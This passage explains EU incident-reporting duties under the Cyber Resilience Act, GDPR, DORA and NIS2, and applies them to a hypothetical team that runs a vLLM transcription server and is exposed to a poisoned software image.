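| Law and event | Who reports | First deadline | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | Manufacturer | 24 hours | Fuller report within 72 hours; final report a month after that |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaw | Manufacturer | 24 hours | Fuller report within 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround |
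| GDPR, breach of personal data | Organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours | Tell the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| DORA, major incident in finance | Financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | Second report within 72 hours; final report within a month |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting deadlines start to run when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that a reportable event has happened. A customer's complaint or a news story can prompt that assessment. The duty to report also covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

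These rules generally don't apply to a team that only runs a model for other people to use. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the European Commission's guidance of 27 July, under which the rules cover software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves. Software that runs on someone else's server is usually a service, which the rules don't cover. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it is the best available indication of how the Commission reads the law.

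The hypothetical team's vLLM server is therefore outside the Act while it serves only the company's own staff. That could change if the company sold `vllm-audio` to customers as an image, because the company would then be the manufacturer of that product. It could also change if the company sold a meeting app that couldn't transcribe without the team's server, because the server would then count as part of the app.

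The vLLM project gives its software away, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not normally treat free open-source software as being on the market, though it can if the publisher uses the software to make money from other products. Organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties as "stewards", but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes their reporting as still to come. The team therefore can't rely on a legal deadline to make every publisher in its stack announce a poisoned image quickly.

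For the invented team, data protection law matters more. Recordings of meetings contain names, voices and opinions, so if the company is subject to the GDPR, the theft of recordings could trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline. Companies that sell cloud or managed IT services may also have to report the incident under NIS2, the EU's law on the security of important services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (European Commission, 2024) classes an incident at such a provider as significant if, among other cases, trade secrets could leak or the direct loss could exceed €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

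A manufacturer can send the first report before it knows the cause. ENISA's form for the 24-hour warning requires little more than a title, the names of the manufacturer and the product, and whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act. The person reporting needs an EU Login account, which the manufacturer can create in advance. ENISA recommends registering on the reporting platform only when there is something to report, and the later identity check doesn't delay the submission.
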